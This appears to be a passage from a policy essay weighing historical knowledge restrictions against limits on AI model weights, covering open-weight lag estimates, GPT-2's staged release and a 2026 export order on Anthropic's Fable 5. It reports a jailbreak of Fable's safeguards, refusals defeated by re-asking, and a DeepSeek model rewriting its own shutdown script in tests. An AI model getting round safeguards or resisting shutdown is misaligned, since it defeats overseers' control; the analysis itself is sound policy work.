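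The request therefore delayed the full papers by about half a year. No one is known to have misused them since, but a small risk of catastrophe usually comes to nothing, so this doesn't show that the fears were foolish. The delay gave the researchers time to explain their results and the American government time to write a new policy on reviewing such research. The pause in the experiments let laboratories and funders discuss safety before the work resumed. But the dispute also made two technical papers famous, which made them more likely to attract the attention of terrorists.

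### Comparing the three cases

| | Fission | Cryptography | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders at the start | A few laboratories in several countries | One British agency, then academics in many countries | Two laboratories, with about 1,000 experts wanting the details |
| Scarce materials needed | Fissile material and huge plants | None beyond a computer | Specialist team and laboratory, though the virus occurs in nature |
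| Use to defenders | Very little | Very large | Some, mainly in watching for dangerous strains |
| What ended or weakened the secrecy | Publication in 1939; later spies, rediscovery and official disclosure | Independent rediscovery within about 4 to 6 years | The advisers' reversal after about 3 months |

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to get out, because any one of them can reveal it. Suppose that each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others. Ten people will then all keep quiet about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a thousand will all keep quiet only about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). That supports Fouchier's doubt about sharing the details of his work with a thousand experts, although real people don't act independently and aren't equally tempted to talk. The Manhattan Project reduced this risk by giving most employees only a fragment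 of the information. That can work in a factory, but a health official who has to recognise a dangerous virus needs more than a fragment.

A secret can be rediscovered even if everyone who knows it keeps it. The teams in Paris and New York made the same measurement at almost the same time, and GCHQ lost its lead in public-key cryptography when researchers who didn't know about its work made the same discoveries. In both cases, earlier published work had made the next step fairly obvious to a skilled researcher. Withholding Fermi's graphite result worked better because the Germans made a mistake when they tried to find it themselves, and nobody in New York could have counted on that.

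How much a leak matters depends on whether the weapon requires scarce materials. With Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to produce fissile material. The code of a computer virus, as Wellerstein pointed out to D'Agostino, is already the finished weapon. H5N1 falls somewhere between, because a reader of the papers would have needed no rare material, only rare skills, which tend to spread.

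The most important difference may be whether defenders can use the knowledge, as Bellovin learned from withholding his own research. Around 1990 he discovered a way to corrupt the system that directs internet users to the right computer. Instead of publishing his paper, he shared it only with trusted colleagues and an emergency response team. The attack appeared anyway, whether through a leak, a theft or rediscovery, and he concluded that withholding the paper had mainly delayed countermeasures. If he had withheld it only for a fixed period, as people who find software flaws now usually do, defenders might have had time to prepare and a reason to hurry.

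## Limits of the historical evidence and differences between past cases and AI

Bellovin learned that withholding his paper had failed when the attack appeared anyway. If it had never appeared, he couldn't have known whether secrecy had prevented it. The economic studies have the same limitation and several others, which don't all bias the results in the same direction.

### Harm that never happened

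Economists count later patents, papers and products as benefits. Gross could show that secrecy orders reduced citations, but his data could not show whether any order kept a weapon from the enemy. Leaving out the harms that secrecy may have prevented biases the evidence against restriction.

Some follow-on work may be harmful. If a paper explains how to make one virus more transmissible, some of the papers that cite it may do the same for another virus. If a restriction prevented those papers, a study that counts citations would record a loss, even if preventing them was the restriction's purpose. This problem hardly matters for German chemistry handbooks, but it matters a great deal for AI. People who disagree about how fast AI should progress would also disagree about whether a fall in citations to capability-relevant papers was a success or a failure.

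The most dangerous knowledge is also largely missing from the studies. Inventors can't cite an invention that is still secret, so economists have to study knowledge that officials eventually thought safe to release. That knowledge probably had the least potential for harm, so studying it again makes restriction look worse than it might be for more dangerous knowledge.

### Work that moved elsewhere

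A difference-in-differences estimate does not show how much society as a whole lost. Suppose that a restriction leads some researchers to leave one field for a second, while a third field carries on as before:

| Papers a year (invented numbers) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 80 |
| Field the researchers join | 100 | 120 |
| Comparison field | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

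A study comparing the restricted field with the comparison field will correctly find a 20% fall, even though total output has not changed. Treating that 20% as society's loss would overstate the harm from restriction.

However, some effort seems to disappear. In Gross's data, owners who received secrecy orders on all their wartime patent applications became less likely to patent in any field, not just the affected ones. The gap between them and owners with almost no secret applications was 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and 36 points in 1951–55. Their engineers may have gone on inventing for other companies, which these figures would not show.

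The bias can also make a restriction look less harmful than it was. After the United States put Chinese firms on the Entity List, other Chinese firms in the same technical fields also patented less. If the comparison group includes these other firms, the estimate will understate the total drop in patenting.

### Wartime changes and forgotten secrets

A war changes many things besides access to knowledge, and the direction of the resulting bias depends on which change mattered most. If the military draft disrupted the isolated fields more than others, or if the general growth of American science explains some of the research that followed the German reprints, the studies overstate the harm of restriction. But military contracts may have hidden some of the harm from secrecy orders, and wartime classification may have made the orders look more effective than they were, which would make the case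 for restriction look too strong.

Case histories have a different problem because people hear about secrets mainly when they leak. Suppose a government keeps 100 secrets and 20 of them leak. If historians learn of all 20 leaks but only 10 of the secrets that held, two thirds of the secrets they know about will have leaked, when the true rate is 20%. This makes restriction look less effective than it was. Undetected theft has the opposite effect, because an agency may believe a secret is safe years after a rival has copied it.

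The wartime inventions Gross studied come closest to an unselected sample, since he found most of them in government records rather than through famous leaks. Their technical terms largely stayed out of public view until 1945. This suggests that the best-known cases make secrecy look less reliable than it is, at least for keeping inventions out of print for a few years.

### Copying and recall

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare released weights with the encryption software that the United States tried to control in the 1990s. Those controls are the closest precedent, and they suggest restricting weights after release will be less effective than most past restrictions on inventions.

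A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers has much more control. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from users everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski offer GPS as a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. Control over a hosted model is therefore strong at first, but it gives those who depend on the model a reason to replace it.

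Nobody can recall a published book or a released open-weight model, but the model's developer could have offered a hosted version instead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers can patch or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be hazardous. OpenAI can't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

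A released model can't be recalled, which makes waiting more valuable, though it doesn't make a secret easier to keep. In an invented example, a release has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 60. Its expected value is 9 − 6 = 3, so releasing the model is better than never releasing it. If a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay reduced the benefit from 10 to 8, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the model would be released only if the expected outcome was good. The advantage of waiting disappears if testing reveals nothing or a rival releases a similar model in the meantime.

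The bird flu papers are the closest historical case. The American advisers could ask the journals to hold back details and later change their minds, but they could not have undone publication.

One way to judge an open release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. For instance, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%, although each might look acceptable compared with the one before.

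### Computing power

Encryption software ran on ordinary computers, but training an advanced AI model takes huge numbers of scarce chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. This makes restricting AI more effective than restricting cryptography was. The closest parallel is the control of uranium and plutonium.

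The parallel between chips and fissile material weakens once a developer has trained a model. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but anyone with a trained model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than training required. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. They also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

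Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Few hobbyists could afford that many chips, but a company or government could buy or rent them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from the largest open-weight models.

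### Unwritten skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge, skill that experts can't fully put into words, is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. In their view, if designers stopped work and died without training successors, later engineers would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if they had the old documents.

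The physicists who began the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be easy once they had the material, but Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) recounts that he and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer simulations could not replace the judgement they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that training a good designer takes about ten years.

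Countries that tried to copy a bomb also found it hard. Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that the Soviet Union, even with Fuchs's description of the American design, took slightly longer to build a bomb than the Americans had. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years. Even inside the United States, a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, failed in its first two tests despite having full access to documents from Los Alamos.

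None of these cases isolates the effect of skill. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and Livermore was trying out new designs and materials. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that computers weren't enough, although the minority who supported a ban agreed with them about skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone with fissile material might build a crude weapon without much of this skill. Dennis's more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better. He thinks a lack of skill is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first.

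Equipment can gradually take the place of skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. But equipment isn't always enough. Iraq bought much of what it wanted for its nuclear programme and still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also set the programme back.

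Someone who downloads a model needs almost none of the skill that went into training it, so the need for tacit knowledge limits the spread of AI less than it limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The closest comparison is the PCR machine. A stored copy of a model would also work as well in thirty years as it does today, whereas human skill fades. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats that loss of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

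Training a new frontier model is more like designing a bomb. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it takes know-how that leading laboratories have accumulated and that money alone can't buy. This makes training methods somewhat harder to copy even after a paper describes them, but this protection is weaker when researchers can take their experience to a new employer or country.

AI may also reduce the need for human skill in other fields. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to infer the unwritten rules behind experts' decisions and pass them on to novices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports an August 2025 OpenAI finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological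 weapons.

A written test measures only the part of a skill that someone has put into words, so it can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Physical limits also remain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models nuclear proliferation on the assumption that AI greatly shortens design work but can't remove the delays in producing material. Still, if AI can supply some of the missing skill, a leaked recipe will be useful to more people, which raises both the harm prevented by keeping it secret and the harm done if secrecy fails.

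### Number of developers and speed of obsolescence

Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from the United States or China. An agreement to restrict AI would therefore need fewer countries than one among academic cryptographers would have. But it would need rivals to cooperate, and several Chinese companies routinely release their models' weights. The situation resembles that of fission research in early 1939, when a handful of laboratories could have kept their results secret, but one refusal in Paris defeated the plan. Restricting AI is likely to be less effective than restricting fission research was in 1940, when only American journals still had to be persuaded.

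AI knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous ability that first requires 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold in California's SB 53, would require only 5 × 10²⁵ after sixteen months. The law would then no longer cover a new model with that ability. A restriction on a fixed level of ability therefore becomes harder to maintain each year, even if nobody steals anything.

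A short-lived restriction may still be worthwhile, depending on its purpose. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival loses little when last year's methods get out. But if it fears that someone will use a model to make a pathogen, last year's model is as dangerous as ever unless defences have improved. In the closest historical parallel, Celera controlled some gene sequences for a short time, and research on those genes still lagged afterwards. Even a brief restriction can therefore do lasting harm to research.

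### The size of the worst case

Most of the inventions in the patent studies could do only limited harm if an official wrongly allowed publication. With advanced AI, many supporters of restriction fear a catastrophe that society could not undo. Such a risk could make a restriction worth having even if it usually fails, though it doesn't make secrets easier to keep. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as losing the research, the restriction needs to reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points to break even.

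This argument can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough, and nobody can check whether the restriction would reduce the risk by 0.1 points. The dispute over H5N1 is the closest precedent, since a small group might have caused a pandemic without a state's factories, and experts disagreed about how likely that was.

Restriction can create dangers of its own. In July 2026 a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. It also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Several of these companies benefit commercially from open models, but Bellovin made a similar argument about defenders based on his own experience.

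### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose controlling chips as governments control uranium, or setting up an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Others borrow ideas from nuclear strategy. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, is a form of deterrence in which countries might not try to dominate through AI if their rivals could sabotage the attempt.

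The writers who discuss secrecy are mostly doubtful about it. Toby Ord argues from the history of Soviet spying that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rivals close behind. He concludes that researchers should not put off work on AI safety until just before they build very powerful systems. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can worsen decisions within an organisation and damage the trust countries need to cooperate. They count excessive secrecy among the reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country that calls for limits on AI while leading in the field can expect the same suspicion.

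Other writers think the analogy misleads because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies develop most of it. Software is also harder to monitor than uranium, and people disagree about the dangers of AI far more than they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still provide useful concepts, warnings about what fails, and support for considering ambitious proposals, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

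This is a good defence of using nuclear history to think about AI, but not of using it to predict that a particular restriction will work, because that does require the two cases to be similar. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because the review included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to draw lessons for AI. Someone who thought the comparison worthless would have little reason to write one.

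Zaidi and Dafoe add that the early atomic age is a single case with a possibly biased record.

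## Limits on model weights

Historians can only guess how long the Soviet Union would have needed to build a bomb without spies. Researchers can more easily estimate how far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones, because they can give both the same tests. They find the most capable closed model that the best open-weight model can match, then count the months between the two releases.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

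The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders.

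The lag may have grown since then. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only older models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, the large Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest closed models. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while American frontier models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

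Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May 2026, is that open models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Other tests suggest a longer lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the private ones are a better guide.

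All these figures measure the lag behind released models. Developers use their own models before releasing them, so their real lead is longer. The lag also depends partly on access to the closed models, because other developers can train their own models on the closed models' answers, which is called distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in a post for the company that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A developer that keeps its weights secret but sells the model's answers still lets others copy some of what the model has learned.

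### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried withholding weights when far less was at stake. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and said that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. At first it released only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

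The two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy in August, six months after the announcement. They made it using OpenAI's published description and about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics could say that the danger was imaginary, and supporters could say that the delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. Nobody can tell who was right, because there was no comparison group. The rediscovery took about as long as open-weight developers now take to match a closed model, although training a leading model today takes far more money and computing power. The cost of training has kept most people from catching up, but a few well-funded companies have still done so.

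### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved organisations for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems checked its users' requests and passed risky ones, such as those about hacking, to an older model.

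Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

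The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

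The administration feared that hostile users would bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model's hacking skills. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, presidential adviser David Sacks said the government had warned Amodei and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who said the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

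Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told officials that Amazon's bypass was narrow and did not unlock the model's full abilities. In one case the bypass had led Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard across the industry would stop all new releases.

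If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers who knew only Amazon's technique. The tests are less reassuring about bypasses in general, because someone had found one within days of the release, and Anthropic thought people would probably eventually find one that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). That day OpenAI said it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved, following a request from the administration. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies were cleared for Mythos. The government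 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and address security risks, as DW reports, and to let officials test its most advanced models before release. It also added a safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption to users continued after the shutdown ended.

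The legal basis for the order remains doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to the foreigner's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of the technology. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract part of the technology. But the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

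### What a 19-day shock can show

No economist appears to have published a study of the order's effects, and a good one would be hard to do. The public had used Fable for only three days before losing it, so there is almost no earlier period to compare against. The order would have allowed a comparison between Americans and foreigners, but Anthropic shut Fable down worldwide, so both groups lost access.

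Roughly 200 firms had been using Mythos, and the best remaining comparison is probably between those that regained it soon after 26 June and those that had to wait. Researchers could count the software flaws each group reported. However, the government favoured organisations that protect computer systems and infrastructure, and these might have reported more flaws anyway.

Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence about the effects of a long restriction. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so users lost only the newest models' improvements. Many could have postponed work for 19 days, whereas a permanent ban would make them change tools or drop projects. The usual measures of follow-on innovation would also change too slowly to show an effect, since citations to the reprinted German science books took five years to rise clearly.

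The expectation of another order may matter more than the days lost in the shutdown. Burnside, a lawyer, advised businesses afterward to identify which operations depend on a single model and have a comparable one ready. This advice isn't evidence that businesses did so, but if many did, the order increased demand for substitutes, including open-weight models that no government can switch off. Other countries similarly responded to American control of GPS by seeking substitutes.

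### The cases for openness and restriction

The debate over open weights intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. More than 50 technology companies backed a letter against broad limits, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI later backed it too, but Anthropic did not.

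Supporters of openness say open weights increase competition and give customers more control. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone, and the supplier can't change or withdraw the model. Open-weight models are also cheap. In AISI's network test, an attempt cost about $85 with the closed comparison models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Some safety research requires the weights because researchers need to examine what happens inside the model.

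Openness can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

One argument for restriction is that a developer can't monitor the users of published weights, ban criminals or keep its safeguards in place. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. Low prices help attackers as much as hospitals. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

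Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones, and quotes critics such as Sacks who warn that big companies could use safety rules to keep competitors out. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips people need to run open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but expects that limits would favour large AI companies and not stop sophisticated attackers.

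The two sides disagree less about ordinary models than they appear to. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on the whole category. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a future model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. Whether broad access helps defenders more could well differ between software and viruses, so a single rule for all open weights would probably be wrong for one of them.

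### What a few months of delay are worth

The observed lag gives a rough value for λ, the average number of leaks or rediscoveries a year in the delay model. A lag of four months corresponds to λ = 3, and one of seven months to λ = 1.7. To justify keeping weights closed for one year, the harm averted by each year of delay must be 2.1 to 3.2 times the benefit lost in each year of restriction. To justify keeping them closed for three years, it must be 5.2 to 9 times that benefit.

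These thresholds are probably too high. They are based on the assumption that law-abiding people lose the benefit until the restriction ends, but once an equally good open-weight model appears, those people can use it too. Unlike a theft, its release is public, so a developer or government would know when secrecy had become pointless. If it then ended the restriction, the policy would be worthwhile as long as the harm averted in a year exceeded the benefit lost in a year.

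Even after an equivalent open model appears, researchers can't find out why Claude behaves as it does by examining GLM. Open models also take several months to match each new closed model, so people who rely on open weights are always behind.

Open-weight models lag the frontier only briefly because a few companies keep releasing weights for models close to it. If a change in policy stopped these releases, misusers and honest researchers would both wait longer for open models of similar ability.

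A few months may be enough to prepare a defence, depending on what has to be done. The table gives the chance that defenders finish before an open-weight model catches up. The defenders' average times are invented, and actual times vary randomly around them.

| Average time defenders need | Open models catch up at random, after six months on average | Open models catch up after exactly six months |
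|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 99.8% |
| 3 months | 67% | 86% |
| 1 year | 33% | 39% |
| 3 years | 14% | 15% |

Finding and fixing a browser flaw could take a month or less. Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview on Firefox is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after the model appeared. Replacing a hospital's old equipment could take a year or more, and preparing for a new virus could take several years. A six-month head start is therefore much more useful against hacking than against a pandemic.

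Defenders also have to get their fixes to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. A defender who uses a closed model to find hundreds of flaws, then publishes the fixes but ships them slowly, could give attackers with an open-weight model a list of targets.

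### Keeping weights closed and secure

The most direct American attempt to control weights came in January 2025, when the Biden administration required exporters to get a licence before sending the weights of some closed models abroad. According to the Japanese firm Timewell, the rule applied to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. An American company might therefore have needed a licence to copy its weights to its own computers overseas, but not to publish them online.

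In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the larger package that contained the weights rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of the package. Harvard Law Review quotes the administration's complaint that the package "stifled American innovation". The weights rule never took effect, so it left no evidence for either side.

The rule would probably have done little harm to follow-on research, because it covered only weights that companies already kept secret. It was also sensible to exempt models that had fallen behind the best open-weight models, since restricting them would no longer have protected anything. The rule might have affected where companies built data centres, and it would have given foreign governments another reason to develop their own models.

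Securing a company's weights against theft also takes nothing away from outside researchers, who could not use those files anyway. The burden falls on the company's own staff, who may find it harder to solve problems together, as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

How much security helps depends on who would steal the weights. Suppose open-weight developers take six months on average to match a closed model (a rate of 2 a year), and thieves who would publish its weights succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year. The average delay before the ability becomes public is then 1/2.5 years, or 4.8 months. Cutting the theft rate to 0.1 a year raises the delay to only 5.7 months, because open-weight developers would then nearly always match the model before thieves published it. Security can do little to keep an ability from criminals once they can download an equivalent model.

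A foreign government may gain much more from theft. If it steals every new model, it has no lag, and it can keep the weights to itself. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will get ahead of the United States in AI, and such a government would care a great deal about six months. So security against spies is worth having even when it would hardly delay ordinary criminals.

The harder decision for a developer is whether to publish the weights of a new model. Studies of research inputs suggest that closed weights could hinder people who want to examine or retrain a model, much as restrictive terms held back research on Celera's genes and DuPont's mice. The loss should be smaller for people who only need a model's answers, because they can pay for the hosted version. AI researchers can also use an open-weight model that is several months behind, while Celera's users had no nearly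 equivalent genome until the public project caught up.

A few months can still matter in a fast-moving field. In the First World War, scientists who lost access to the most important foreign research suffered far more than those who lost ordinary papers, and the best closed models may now be as important to some researchers. But the war delayed journals by much more than a few months and also cut off personal contact. Keeping only frontier weights closed would probably do less damage than the war did, as long as other companies continue to release good models.

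People who can't get the best models will also look for substitutes. After the 2007 export rule, Chinese firms that lost access to American goods patented more. If American companies keep their weights closed and Chinese companies do not, developers around the world have a reason to build on the Chinese models. The United States might then lose some of its influence over how people use AI, even if it still had the most capable models. None of the historical studies measures this loss.

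### Vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI already give some users access to hosted models that they consider too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic does this through its Glasswing programme, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with advanced hacking skills only to vetted researchers, companies and government partners. In testing, Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

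Vetted access to a hosted model is safer than circulating a secret paper. Anyone who has read a paper can pass it on, but someone approved to use Mythos never receives the weights, and Anthropic can cancel the account. The user could still share a flaw that the model found, lend out the account, or collect its answers to train another model.

It is less clear how much of the lost research vetted access would restore. Wartime secrecy orders did not detectably harm follow-on work on military contractors' inventions, but permission to share may not have been the reason. Approval can also be hard to get, as most Chinese companies found under the 2007 export rule.

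A list of approved users is also likely to leave out many of the people who would benefit most. When Bell had to license its patents for free, start-ups and individual inventors responded far more than large, old companies. The organisations with early access to Mythos included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco. When the government first relaxed its June order, it approved only American organisations.

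Giving access mainly to large companies matters less for defence than for research. Apple, Google and Microsoft make software that billions of people use, so fixing their flaws first protects many users who will never see the model. But a scientist with an unusual idea needs direct access, and a large company's access is not a good replacement. Vetted access is therefore better suited to giving defenders a head start than to preserving the variety of research, unless small laboratories can also get approval quickly.

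### Release after testing

DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that makes some releases depend on tests. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will test each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It then gives the model a level in each area:

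| Level | Ability compared with other models | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis of unacceptable risks, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

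Approval to offer a model online does not extend to releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will test models intended for open release with its online service's filters turned off, because people who download the weights get the model without those filters. In a recent evaluation by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the company's filters on and 40% with them off. People who download the weights can also train the model further, so a complete test would include versions that have been trained not to refuse.

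The L1 rule is based on marginal risk, since a model weaker than one already available probably gives attackers little new. However, each L2 release becomes the standard for the next L1 model, as does any release by a competitor with no safety policy, so the level of ability that gets only ordinary tests will keep rising. The requirement to compare stronger models with fixed limits on unacceptable risk could stop this rise if DeepSeek sets the limits well and keeps to them.

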